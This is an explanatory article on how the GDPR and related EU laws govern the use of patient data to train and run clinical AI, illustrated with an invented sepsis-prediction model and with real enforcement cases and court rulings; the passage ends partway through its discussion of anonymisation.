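# Clinical artificial intelligence in Europe: ethics, accountability and the GDPR

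## What is clinical AI, and what does the GDPR ask of those who use patient data?

Clinical artificial intelligence (clinical AI) is software that uses machine learning to help diagnose or treat patients, predict or document their health, or give advice about it. The software derives its rules from examples, which in medicine are mostly patients' records, such as scans, blood results, doctors' letters and diagnoses. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what anyone may do with those records. It is a general law that covers shops and employers as well as hospitals, and it does not mention artificial intelligence.

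### The main kinds of clinical AI

Image reading is among the most developed uses of clinical AI. Most such systems are neural networks, programs that learn visual patterns from large sets of images in which experts have already marked the tumour or fracture. *AI in healthcare*, part of a review of AI uptake in the EU by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a typical product, a tool from the Danish company Radiobotics that marks suspected fractures on a copy of the X-ray. The radiologist can look at both the copy and the untouched original before deciding. Similar software can point out polyps during a colonoscopy, and *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Mohajer-Bastami, Moin and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomised trial in which doctors who used it found more precancerous growths. In Slovakia, software that outlines the organs on a scan before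 radiotherapy halved the time oncologists spent on that job, according to *AI integration in healthcare* (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 2025).

Risk prediction software uses the age, pulse, laboratory values and past diagnoses in a patient's record to estimate the probability of an event such as a heart attack or kidney failure. Mohajer-Bastami and colleagues report that such models have predicted heart failure better than older risk calculators.

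Triage software sorts patients or scans by urgency. The Accident Hospital Berlin installed such a system in 2021 to move scans with a suspected brain bleed or lung clot to the front of the queue. Documentation software turns the conversation between doctor and patient into a written note. Patient-facing software responds to patients directly. For example, a symptom checker from the Polish company Infermedica collects a patient's complaints in a chat and gives the clinician a structured summary with a list of likely diagnoses.

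All of these systems go through training, validation and use. In training, the developer gives the software examples with known outcomes, and the software adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. In validation, the developer tests the model on records it was not trained on, ideally from another hospital, because a model can fit its training records very well and still fail elsewhere. In use, the model takes data about a new patient and returns an answer.

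Validation usually measures sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Mohajer-Bastami and colleagues give 90% and 88% for software that looks for early cancerous change in Barrett's oesophagus, a disorder of the lining of the gullet. Even with this accuracy, most alarms can be false when few patients have the condition. If 50 of every 1,000 patients have it, the model catches 45 of them and raises 114 false alarms among the other 950, so about seven in ten alarms are false. There is also some reason to doubt the published figures. The same review cites a 2019 meta-analysis of studies that compared deep learning with human readers of medical images, and 99% of those studies lacked rigorous methods.

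### How far European health systems use it

Most European countries now use some clinical AI. In a survey by the World Health Organization's European office, 32 of 50 countries (64%) reported AI-assisted diagnostics and half reported chatbots for patients (WHO/Europe, *Is your doctor's AI safe?*, 2025). Dell'Anna and Yilmaz add that 40% reported AI in logistics and administration. The shares are higher among the 27 EU states, at 74% for diagnostics and 63% for chatbots, according to *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, a notice from the United Nations' regional information centre (UNRIC).

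These figures are counts of countries, and a country is included even if only a few clinics use a tool. Italy and the United Kingdom, for instance, reported diagnostic AI only as informal use in some facilities. Counts of hospitals are scarce, and the OECD found no comparable data across the EU. It cites van Leeuwen and colleagues, who followed 69 Dutch radiology departments and found 14 with approved AI software in 2020 and 23 in 2022. It also cites a 2024 survey by Zanardo and colleagues, in which 48% of 572 European radiology professionals said they already used AI, though people with an interest in AI were probably more likely to reply. WHO/Europe collected its EU data between June 2024 and March 2025, and use has very likely grown since.

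### An invented case: the sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment is important. Suppose a company and three hospitals want software that warns nurses before the signs are obvious. They train a model on 200,000 patient records, each with the patient's age, pulse, temperature, blood results, medication and eventual diagnosis. The model recalculates each ward patient's risk of developing sepsis every hour and alerts the nurse when the risk passes a threshold. Once the model has passed its tests, the company sells it to other hospitals as a medical device.

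### How the GDPR applies to patient data

The GDPR covers the "processing" of "personal data", and Article 4 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines both terms broadly. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Processing is nearly anything done with data, from collection and storage to consultation and erasure, so it includes both training a model on patient records and running it on a new patient. If the hospitals remove the names from the 200,000 records but keep a key that links each record to a patient, the data are pseudonymised but still personal for the hospitals, and the GDPR still applies to them. Some patients in a sepsis project will have died, and the regulation does not protect their data, though national law may.

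A company outside the EU, for example in California, must also comply with the GDPR if it offers a symptom checker to people in the EU. The United Kingdom has kept its own version of the regulation since it left the EU.

Health data belong to the special categories, along with genetic data, data on ethnic origin and several others. Article 9 forbids their use unless one of ten exceptions applies, including medical care and scientific research. Article 6 also requires a legal basis, such as consent or a task in the public interest, as it does for all personal data, so the sepsis project needs both an exception and a legal basis to use the same records.

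Even with both, the partners must follow the principles in Article 5 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* for as long as they hold the data.

| Principle | What it means for the sepsis project |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | The partners need a legal basis, must treat the patients fairly and must be open with them about what happens to their data. |
| Purpose limitation | Doctors collected the records in order to treat people, and any new purpose must be compatible with that one. Scientific research counts as compatible if the partners put safeguards in place. |
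| Data minimisation | The partners may use only the data that the model needs. Home addresses stay out unless someone can justify them. |
| Accuracy | The hospitals must take reasonable steps to correct wrong entries, such as a sepsis diagnosis that later tests ruled out. |
| Storage limitation | The partners must delete the records, or make them anonymous, when the work no longer requires them. Research data may stay longer. |
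| Integrity and confidentiality | The partners must guard the records against theft, loss and unauthorised access. |
| Accountability | The partners must be able to demonstrate that they follow the other six principles. |

Minimisation is the hardest principle to apply to machine learning, because developers often do not know in advance which of several hundred laboratory values will help to predict sepsis, and usually find out by trying them all. Accountability perhaps has the widest practical effect, because it obliges the partners to keep evidence of their own compliance. This evidence includes the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written risk analysis that Article 35 requires before high-risk processing, such as a project with 200,000 health records.

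Patients have the right to ask for a copy of their data, to have errors corrected and, in some situations, to have data erased or object to its use. Special rules apply to decisions made by software without human involvement. Article 11 contains a limit that matters for research. If the company can show that it cannot tell which record belongs to whom, a patient who wants a copy must first supply the information that makes the link possible.

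Each country has an independent data protection authority, which can investigate a hospital, order it to stop using data and impose fines. The national authorities agree on common guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Breaching the Article 5 principles, the rules on legal basis and special categories of data, or patients' rights carries a maximum fine of €20 million or, for a company with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 4% of that turnover. Each country decides whether its authority may fine public bodies, which include many hospitals.

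### Who is the controller at each stage

Most of these duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. Each party's role depends on what it actually does, even if the contract says otherwise.

While the three hospitals treat patients, each is the controller for its own records, and a firm that hosts the record system is a processor. For training, the company and the hospitals decide together to build a sepsis model and choose the records, which makes all four joint controllers. They must agree among themselves who informs the patients and who answers their requests. The company is not a processor here because it has its own purpose, which is to develop a product to sell. It would be a processor if the hospitals had hired it only to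 build a model for their wards. All four remain joint controllers when the model is validated on the same hospitals' records.

A hospital that buys the software and runs it on its own patients is the controller. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company is the hospital's processor. If it runs on the hospital's computers and the company never sees the data, the company has no role under the GDPR for those patients' data. If the company later collects alerts and outcomes from its customers to improve the model for its own purposes, it becomes a controller again and needs its own legal basis.

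The GDPR therefore places few obligations on a company that sells a bad model but doesn't process patient data, and other EU laws apply there. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) requires the manufacturer to show that the software is safe and works clinically before it may carry the CE mark, the sign that a product may be sold in the EU. The AI Act adds duties specific to AI, such as managing the algorithm's risks. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these duties take effect for medical devices on 2 August 2028. The European Health Data Space (EHDS) lets researchers and companies apply to reuse health records from across the EU. Product liability law lets an injured patient claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence.

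### Confidentiality, data protection and medical ethics

Medical confidentiality, which is far older than data protection law, is the duty of doctors and nurses not to disclose what they learn about a patient. Data protection law covers every use of patient data, including uses that reveal nothing to anyone outside the hospital. The two overlap in places. For example, hospitals that rely on the GDPR's exception for medical care must put the data in the charge of someone with a duty of professional secrecy. Medical ethics concerns whether an act is right, and an act can be lawful but still wrong.

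The sepsis project could meet one requirement and fail another. A nurse who mentions a patient's alert to a visitor breaks confidentiality. If the hospitals train the model on site with their own staff, they preserve confidentiality, but they may still breach the GDPR's transparency rules if they never inform the patients. Even if the paperwork is flawless, the model may miss sepsis more often in one group of patients than in another.

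Medical ethicists commonly work with four principles: autonomy (the patient's right to decide), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. *Ethical concerns and strategies for implementing artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Wubineh, Deriba and Gemeda, 2026) also recommends them for judging AI. In disputes about clinical AI, autonomy mostly comes up as a question of consent, non-maleficence as a question of safety, and justice as a question of bias. These pairings are approximate. For example, a patient who agrees to an operation has not agreed to research on her records, but because the GDPR offers five legal bases besides consent, a hospital may be able to use those records lawfully without asking her. Beneficence is easy to forget, but it is the reason to use the records at all, since a model that catches sepsis early could save lives.

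Wubineh and colleagues reviewed 22 empirical studies and sorted the concerns in them into seven themes. Opacity was a prominent concern, as doctors had trouble explaining to patients the output of systems they did not understand themselves. Thirteen of the studies were qualitative, mostly interviews, so the review is good evidence of what clinicians, patients and developers worry about but weak evidence of how often the harm occurs.

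Mohammad Amini, Jesus and colleagues (2023) reviewed the same issues early on, with the GDPR in mind, in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Challenges in Healthcare Applications*. They examined more than 70 articles, selected 30 and grouped them under ethics, practical challenges, and law and policy. They found little research on the rights of "data owners", such as how people might learn of and exercise those rights once an AI system has used their data. "Owners" is their term; the GDPR gives patients rights over data about them but does not make them owners. The review also found too little specific ethical guidance for medical AI, especially in nursing.

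Five of the six authors worked for Sensomatt, a Portuguese firm, and the review's case study is the firm's own product, a sensor sheet that lies under a mattress and helps nurses prevent pressure ulcers. To train the model better, the team asked to photograph volunteers from the ceiling in different sleeping positions, and offered face masks and deletion of the pictures after two months. The ethics committee of the Polytechnic Institute of Castelo Branco refused, so the team had to estimate joint positions from pressure maps alone. The decision was the committee's, although Mohammad Amini and colleagues blame "privacy regulations" for the setback. The GDPR would not obviously have forbidden pictures of volunteers who consented, but these volunteers were the institute's own students and staff, who may not have felt free to say no.

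The review appeared before the EU adopted the AI Act and the EHDS, so its discussion of the law is dated. Guidance remains scarce. In July 2026, Kluge (2026), the WHO's regional director for Europe, said in *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* that almost 40% of the region's countries still had no ethical guidance on the use of AI in health.

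## On what legal ground may patient records be used to train a model?

A developer who wants to train a model on patient records needs both a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9. Each partner in a joint project must meet both requirements for its own part of the work. A hospital can therefore have legal grounds to use a record when treating a patient but none for giving the same record to a software company.

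### The legal basis under Article 6

Contract, vital interests and legal obligation, three of the GDPR's six legal bases, rarely fit model training. A hospital can treat a patient without training a model, so the treatment contract does not justify the training. Training seldom saves a particular person's life, and few laws require it. The remaining bases are consent, a task in the public interest and legitimate interests.

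Public hospitals mostly rely on the public-interest basis. A law must give them the task, but it need not describe the research in detail. The fullest current guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which gives Sweden's higher education law and Finland's Data Protection Act as examples. Private bodies may use the same basis if the law covers them. The guidelines are a draft from April 2026, and the EDPB took comments until 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026).

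A company will more often rely on legitimate interests. It must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against patients' interests and rights. The EDPB accepts that commercial research can be a legitimate interest and often gives it significant weight. The company must also consider what patients would reasonably expect and which safeguards it has added. A DPIA does not count as an added safeguard, because the GDPR requires one anyway. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks.

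Most projects can find a legal basis somewhere in this list. Article 9 is usually the harder step.

### Explicit consent

Under Article 9(2)(a), a patient can explicitly consent to the use of their health data, for example by signing a form. The consent must be free, informed and specific, and the patient can withdraw it at any time.

In the EDPB's view, patients can consent freely. But a hospital must not make treatment conditional on consent to research that has no necessary connection with the treatment. It should also avoid relying on consent when illness severely affects a patient's capacity to decide. Sepsis often causes confusion, so many of the patients whose records matter most to the sepsis project could not have consented at the bedside.

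Specific consent is difficult to obtain for machine learning, because hospitals often collect records years before anyone thinks of a model. "Scientific research" is too vague a purpose. The EDPB allows "broad consent" to a defined area, such as cancer research, if the hospital adds safeguards to compensate for the lack of detail. In one of its examples, a network of university hospitals asks patients to agree to research in a list of medical disciplines. The consent covers new treatment data for five years, an ethics committee reviews every project, and the network announces each one on a website and in a newsletter. The alternative is "dynamic consent", in which researchers go back to the patients for each new project.

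Medical ethics and some laws require participants to consent to taking part in research. This consent protects their dignity and bodily integrity, but it does not automatically meet the GDPR's conditions for consent to the use of their data.

The main obstacle to getting consent for old records is the number of patients. *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services* (Meszaros, Minari and Huys, 2022) notes that asking a very large group for explicit consent to a new purpose would take disproportionate effort. The three hospitals in the sepsis project would have to trace up to 200,000 former patients, some of whom have moved or died. Patients who agreed could later withdraw their consent. The partners would then have to stop using their records and, unless they had another legal ground for keeping them, delete or anonymise them. Work done before the withdrawal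 would remain lawful.

### Provision of care

Article 9(2)(h) of the GDPR allows the use of health data that is necessary for diagnosis, treatment or "the management of health or social care systems and services" (quoted in Cicu, Colangelo and Saba, 2024, *Data protection and AI compliance in health research*). A hospital that runs a finished sepsis model on its own ward patients can normally rely on this exception.

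Training is harder to justify on this ground because it uses past patients' records to help future patients, and a commercial model also benefits the company that sells it. The case is weak for a company that builds a product for sale, but stronger for a hospital that adjusts a model on its own wards for its own use, because "management" can be read broadly.

The best-known dispute over what counts as patient care arose in the United Kingdom under the Data Protection Act 1998, which preceded the GDPR. In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to share patient records with Google, the owner of the AI company DeepMind. The Court of Appeal set out the facts in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024). The records identified about 1.6 million people and covered five years of admissions, test results and, in some cases, clinicians' free-text notes. The companies wanted them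 for Streams, an app to alert doctors to acute kidney injury, but the contract also allowed uses beyond patient care. Nobody told the patients or asked for their consent.

Streams used a fixed formula to detect kidney injury, not machine learning. In November 2015, DeepMind obtained ethical approval for a separate project to predict kidney injury with machine learning, but it did not pursue the project. The case matters for AI because developers test and train models on patient records in much the same way.

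The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, found in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law. According to its notice *Royal Free* (2017), patients did not have adequate information about the test. The trust relied on "direct care" in its defence, because British practice assumes that patients consent to the use of their records for their own treatment. The ICO decided that safety tests of an app fell outside direct care. A law firm that the trust hired for an audit concluded the opposite in 2018, but the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of patient data in England, rejected that view. The parties also disagreed about how many records the tests had used. Google gave evidence that it was 200 to 300, while the claimant's lawyer read the ICO's findings as meaning all 1.6 million.

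The ICO did not fine the trust but required it to sign an undertaking to comply with the law. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* explains that a fine under the old act required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The hospitals could keep using Streams, and had stopped using it completely by January 2023.

A patient, Andrew Prismall, then sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the whole group for misuse of private information. Every member must have the same interest in such an action, so the claim had to be viable even for the member with the weakest case. The judges reasoned that a patient who had visited the hospital once for something minor, and had posted about it publicly on social media, would have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the record. The High Court therefore threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal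 agreed in December 2024. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether individual patients had good claims, and both sides accepted that some might, if they were still in time to sue. The ruling makes group compensation for this kind of data sharing very difficult in England, even after a regulator has found a breach.

Italy's authority, the Garante, took an even narrower view of care in a case under the GDPR. Three public health authorities in the Friuli Venezia Giulia region had run algorithms over their patients' records to estimate who was likely to develop complications from Covid-19. According to Enforcement Tracker's *Azienda Universitaria Friuli Occidentale*, the aim was to find suitable tests and treatment in good time. Inside Privacy's *Italian Garante fines three hospitals over their use of AI* (2023) instead says the aim was to set priorities in waiting lists. The health authorities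 argued that they were practising predictive medicine.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that the health authorities had no valid legal ground for the patient profiles, had not informed the patients properly and had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. Predictive medicine of this kind needed the patients' explicit consent. The Garante fined each health authority €55,000 and ordered them to erase the resulting data.

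The Italian decision is stricter than the ICO's in one respect, because the profiles were meant to help the people they described, whereas few of the 1.6 million people in the Royal Free data stood to gain from the tests of Streams. If the care exception does not cover an unrequested risk score for a health authority's own patients, it is very unlikely to cover training a commercial model on their records. However, the decision binds only the Italian parties, and a regulator elsewhere might interpret the exception differently.

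### Public health and substantial public interest

Article 9(2)(i) covers public health, including high standards of quality and safety for health care and medical devices. It suits disease registers and the monitoring of devices already on the market. Article 9(2)(g) covers substantial public interest of any kind.

Both exceptions apply only where another EU or national law permits the use and protects the people concerned. A company that wants to train a sepsis model on public health grounds must identify such a law, show that it covers the project and apply the safeguards it prescribes. Most countries have no law declaring the training of medical AI a substantial public interest, but Italy has had one since 2025.

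### Scientific research

Article 9(2)(j) is the natural exception for most training projects. It allows the use of health data that is necessary for scientific research, again on the basis of EU or national law. That law must be proportionate and include specific measures to protect patients. Researchers must also comply with Article 89, which requires safeguards, above all to keep the use of personal data to a minimum. They must use anonymous data if it is enough for the research, and otherwise pseudonymised data if that is enough.

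A project in a country without a suitable law cannot use the GDPR's research exception, though people often read the regulation as giving researchers a general permission. Where there is no such law, the EDPB directs researchers to explicit consent.

The exception also does not apply if the work is not really research. The GDPR explains the term only in recital 159, part of its introductory text. Under that recital, the term should be read broadly and includes technological development and privately funded research. Recitals are not binding, and Meszaros and colleagues argue that countries have therefore been able to set the scope of "research" for themselves. They also report that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority for the EU's own institutions, is concerned that a company could use the research label to keep data indefinitely and deny people information about it.

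### When is building a product research?

The EDPB's draft guidelines answer with six factors:

- The work follows a systematic method, usually with a research plan.
- It meets the ethical standards of its field.
- Others can check and criticise the results, which the researchers share, subject to limits such as trade secrets.
- Qualified researchers choose their questions and methods free of undue pressure.
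- The work aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing.
- It could contribute something new to science, or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

A project that meets all six criteria counts as research unless there is reason to think otherwise. If it misses some, it may still qualify, but the controller has to explain why.

Profit does not disqualify a project. In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up and a university study bias in generative AI. They win outside funding, submit to ethical review and publish a peer-reviewed paper, and the start-up may then use the results commercially. In an example at the other extreme, a retailer's marketing staff analyse sales data for their own campaigns and do not share the results.

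Much of medical AI lies between these examples. A company may train a model by sound methods, test it carefully and publish one favourable paper, while keeping its code, data and failed experiments secret. The company can cite the EDPB's allowance for trade secrets, but the draft does not specify how much secrecy is too much. Independence is also hard to judge when the research team's employer plans to sell the result. A written protocol and a right for the hospital's researchers to publish unfavourable findings would help considerably.

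Routine product work is easier to classify. When an engineer raises the alert threshold because a customer wants fewer alerts, nobody learns anything of general value. Such work would be unlikely to meet the last two factors, even if the original training met all six.

### Reusing records collected for care

A controller that wants to reuse care records for a new purpose usually has to assess under Article 6(4) whether that purpose is compatible with the original one, considering factors such as the link between the two and the likely consequences for patients. Research with the safeguards of Article 89 needs no such assessment, because the GDPR presumes that it is compatible. The presumption also applies when a hospital passes records to a company for the company's own research.

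Reuse that is compatible with the original purpose still needs a legal basis, and the EDPB treats compatibility and lawfulness as separate questions. A hospital that processes patient records for care as part of a public task can often rely on the same basis for research, but one that relied on consent or a legal obligation usually needs a new basis. Either hospital also needs to check again which Article 9 exception applies, because the exception for care that covered the original record rarely covers research.

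### Three national routes

The research exception depends on national law, so the same project can face quite different conditions from one country to the next. Article 9(4) adds to the variation by letting countries impose further conditions on health and genetic data.

In Germany, Section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act permits research on health data without consent if the data are necessary and the controller's interests substantially outweigh those of the patients. The controller weighs these interests itself and must be able to defend its decision later. The federal states' hospital laws may add further conditions.

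In France, researchers need prior authorisation from the data protection authority, the CNIL, unless their project follows one of its standard methodologies, according to PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA EUR5M for health data warehouse breaches*. The CNIL handled 539 health applications in 2025, as its *Health data* reports, and attaches conditions to the permissions it gives.

Article 8 of Italy's 2025 law on artificial intelligence declares research to build medical AI a matter of substantial public interest, which brings it under Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. Article 8 covers public bodies, non-profit organisations and research hospitals. It also covers private companies in the health sector, but only in projects with one of those partners. All of them may reuse records without direct identifiers and need no new consent, and they can inform patients through a general notice on a website. They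 must notify the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and can start after 30 days unless it blocks the project.

The bill that Cicu and colleagues described in 2024 was more cautious and required an ethics committee's approval. The final article does not mention ethics committees, although other research rules may still require their approval. A website notice and a 30-day wait may not amount to the "suitable and specific" safeguards that the GDPR requires of such a law. The article might not have helped the health authorities in Friuli either, because it covers research to build AI systems, and they were ranking patients.

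The EDPB lists the German and French provisions, and an older Italian one, as examples of national research exceptions, but says it has not examined whether any of them meets the GDPR's standard.

### The IQVIA decision

Some companies try to avoid the two-step test by treating their data as anonymous, since the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. IQVIA Solutions Italy, part of a multinational health data group, did this with a database on about one million patients of 800 general practitioners. It used the database for studies, some commissioned by drug companies. The Garante inspected the company in April 2025 and decided the case on 23 September 2026, according to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026).

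The Garante found that the data were personal. Each patient had a permanent code, so the company could follow one person's diagnoses, prescriptions and vaccinations over the years. This history, combined with year of birth, sex and location, could single people out. The database also held directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients.

The company had relied on anonymity, so the finding left it with no appropriate legal basis. It had also failed to inform the patients adequately, carry out a DPIA, set proper storage periods or secure the data well enough. The Garante fined it €7 million, or roughly €7 per patient. If IQVIA wants to continue, it must comply within 120 days, which includes finding a legal basis, informing the patients and appointing the doctors as its processors. Alternatively, the doctors can anonymise the data independently of IQVIA before the company receives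 it.

The decision concerns a research database and does not mention AI. But a developer who buys "anonymous" records from such a database to train a model would be wise to ask how the seller anonymised them. If the records are not anonymous, the developer may hold personal data with no legal ground for using them.

Even a company with a permit can be fined. In France, the CNIL had authorised two similar databases run by IQVIA, one of which received data from about 14,000 pharmacies. After a television report, patients and associations complained about a lack of transparency, and the CNIL investigated and fined the company €5 million.

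### The test applied to the sepsis project

Suppose the three hospitals are public, the law gives them a research task, and the company is private. The hospitals can rely on the public-interest basis and the company on legitimate interests. For the second step, consent is impractical and the care exception is too narrow, so the partners need the research exception and a national law that supports it. In Germany they would document why the research substantially outweighs the patients' interests. In France they would follow a standard methodology or apply to the CNIL. In Italy they would use the substantial-public-interest route instead, remove direct identifiers, publish a notice, inform the Garante and wait 30 days.

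They must also show that the project is research. A protocol, ethical review and qualified staff would cover several of the EDPB's factors. Novelty is harder to show, since many sepsis models already exist. The partners could, for example, study whether hourly alerts lead to earlier treatment on ordinary wards, and commit to publishing the result even if it is negative.

The legal ground changes as the model goes from development to use. Validation on the same hospitals' records can stay within the research project. A hospital that later runs the product on its patients relies on the care exception. Once the product is on sale, the MDR requires the company to monitor its safety, so a legal obligation and the public health exception may cover the data needed for monitoring. To train the next version on customers' data, the company must go through both steps again.

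### The European Health Data Space

The EHDS is meant to replace much of this national variety with a common route to health records. Regulation (EU) 2025/327 entered into force in March 2025, but its rules on secondary use (use for purposes other than the patient's own care) mostly apply from 26 March 2029. They apply to genetic data and data from clinical trials and research cohorts from 26 March 2031.

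The regulation lists training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices and AI systems, as a permitted form of scientific research. The research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. The regulation also permits product development on these terms, which will give companies a much clearer answer than recital 159 does. Other permitted purposes include teaching and improving care, while policy-making and official statistics are reserved for public bodies.

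The regulation forbids some uses of the data, whatever the applicant's legal basis. Nobody may use it to make decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance, raising their premiums or turning them down for a job. The regulation also forbids using the data for advertising or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or illegal drugs.

If the sepsis company applied in 2029, it would go through these steps:

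1. **Finding the data.** Hospitals, insurers, registries and other "data holders" must describe their datasets for a public catalogue. Individual researchers and very small businesses are generally exempt. The company searches the catalogue for suitable hospital records.
2. **Applying.** The company applies to a "health data access body", a public authority that each country must set up. It describes its purpose, the data it needs and its safeguards. It also has to justify any request for pseudonymised data, because anonymous data are the default.
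3. **The permit.** The access body has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by another three. A permit lasts for up to ten years, and the body can renew it once.
4. **Delivery.** The hospitals normally have three months to hand over the data to the access body, which usually has another two to prepare them. Even without extensions, the company could wait eight months between a complete application and its first look at a record.
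5. **Analysis.** The company works in a "secure processing environment", a protected computer system that logs what users do. It may not try to identify patients, and it can take out only non-personal data. Whether it may take out the trained model therefore depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.
6. **Publication.** The company must make its results public within 18 months of finishing the work.

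The hospitals cannot refuse simply because they would rather keep the data or work with another company. This is a large change, since a developer currently needs a willing partner. Trade secrets and intellectual property get special protection, but they do not automatically exempt a dataset.

Patients do not have to consent, but they can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse the decision. An opt-out applies to permits issued afterwards, so it does not remove a record from a project that already has a permit. For certain important public purposes, countries may let public bodies and those who act for them use the data of people who have opted out. An ordinary commercial developer could not use this exception.

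The two-step test still applies. The EDPB considers that the EHDS's research provision can serve as the Article 9 exception for a company that relies on legitimate interests. The company must still establish that basis under Article 6 and weigh its interests against patients' interests and rights. The sepsis project would then not need to find a suitable national research law, although countries may keep stricter rules for genetic data and some other sensitive types.

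### Finland's early version

Finland has run a similar system since its 2019 act on the secondary use of health and social data, which created a permit authority called Findata. Researchers who wanted records from several hospitals and national registers previously had to approach each one, but Findata can now issue a single permit for all of them. If a project needs data from only one public hospital, that hospital still decides whether to grant access. The three hospitals' sepsis project would therefore go to Findata, while a single-hospital version might not.

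After granting a permit, Findata collects the records, links those that belong to the same person and normally replaces the identities with codes. Researchers then work remotely in Findata's secure environment, Kapseli, or in another environment that meets the official security requirements. They can take out only anonymous results.

The Finnish act gives companies less access to data than the EHDS does. It allows individual-level records for scientific research, but only aggregate statistics for "development and innovation". The sepsis company could use such statistics to find out how many patients over 70 developed sepsis in a given year, but not to train its model, which has to learn from the sequence of pulse, temperature and blood results in each patient. To get those records under the Finnish act, the company would have to qualify as a researcher, while the EHDS explicitly accepts product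 development as part of health research.

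## When do patient data stop being personal, and can a trained model reveal them?

A company that trains a model on anonymous records needs neither a legal basis nor an Article 9 exception. Under recital 26, data are anonymous if nobody can identify the people behind them by means "reasonably likely to be used". The same test applies to a trained model, because it can retain parts of its training records.

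### The test of identifiability

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) contain the most detailed guidance on the test. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October.

The EDPB interprets identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. For example, an insurer that can tell that a record belongs to the only liver transplant patient in a village has identified that patient.

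Patient data stop being personal when the chance of identifying someone is insignificant in practice, even if it is not zero. That chance depends on how detailed the data are, who can get hold of them, what other information could be combined with them, and how much time and money this would take. The assessment includes hackers and rogue employees if they could realistically obtain the data. The EDPB warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, since motives change and people also identify others by accident. A law against re-identification usually reduces the risk meaningfully, because most people obey the law. A contract that forbids it can only supplement technical measures. If even one patient remains identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal unless the holder handles that patient's data separately.

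The draft turns this into three technical criteria:

- **No record isolation.** No combination of values in the data is unique to one patient.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can match the records with other data about the same people.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular patient that general knowledge would not reveal.

Data that meet all three are anonymous. Data that fail one need a closer look and may still turn out to be anonymous.

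The third criterion must not treat general scientific findings as leaks. For example, a dataset may show that smokers often develop lung cancer, and a doctor may then worry about a smoker who was never in it. To tell the two apart, the EDPB suggests producing the anonymised data twice, with and without one patient's record. If both versions support the same conclusion about her, the conclusion does not come from her record.

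### Why removing names is rarely enough

The best-known re-identification of a patient took place in Massachusetts in the 1990s. A state insurance body had released hospital data on about 135,000 state employees and their families, without names but with each person's postcode, date of birth and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list of the city of Cambridge for $20 and looked for the governor, William Weld. As she reported in *k-anonymity* (2002), six people on the list had his date of birth, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his postcode area, which let her find his medical record. The match was not quite certain from the data alone, because the list left out residents who had not registered to vote. Newspapers had also written about Weld's hospital stay, but the method works for people who are not famous too.

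Clinical measurements can be as distinctive as a date of birth. *Addressing Bias, Privacy, Security, and Patient Autonomy in Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Healthcare* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which an algorithm re-identified about 85% of the adults in a health survey by matching their activity-monitor readings to record numbers within the survey. The algorithm did not find anyone's name, but it showed that a pattern of movement can be distinctive enough to identify a person's record.

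Genetic data are even harder to anonymise because relatives share them. If a hospital keeps a dataset from a patient's family, someone else could still use the relatives' genetic information to identify the patient, as Chatzitheodorou points out in *It's all 'relative'*.

Nearly every record in the sepsis project is unique, because it contains a long series of pulse readings and blood results. The partners could round the values and remove the times, but the model needs this detail to recognise a patient who is getting worse. Long histories also made IQVIA's "anonymous" Italian database personal. Re-identification is likely to become easier, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of finding and combining the necessary information. Data that are anonymous today can therefore become personal again, and the EDPB recommends periodic checks.

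### EDPS v SRB: personal for one holder, anonymous for another

Pseudonymised records remain personal data for a hospital that keeps the key. It was long disputed whether they are also personal data for a company that receives them without the key. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, addressed the question in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), a case unrelated to medicine.

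The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the SRB invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It gave each comment a random 33-digit code and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to names. Several respondents complained that the SRB had not told them that Deloitte might receive their data.

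The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them. In 2023 the EU's General Court annulled his decision, partly because he had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The CJEU set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025 and sent the case back to the General Court to decide a remaining point.

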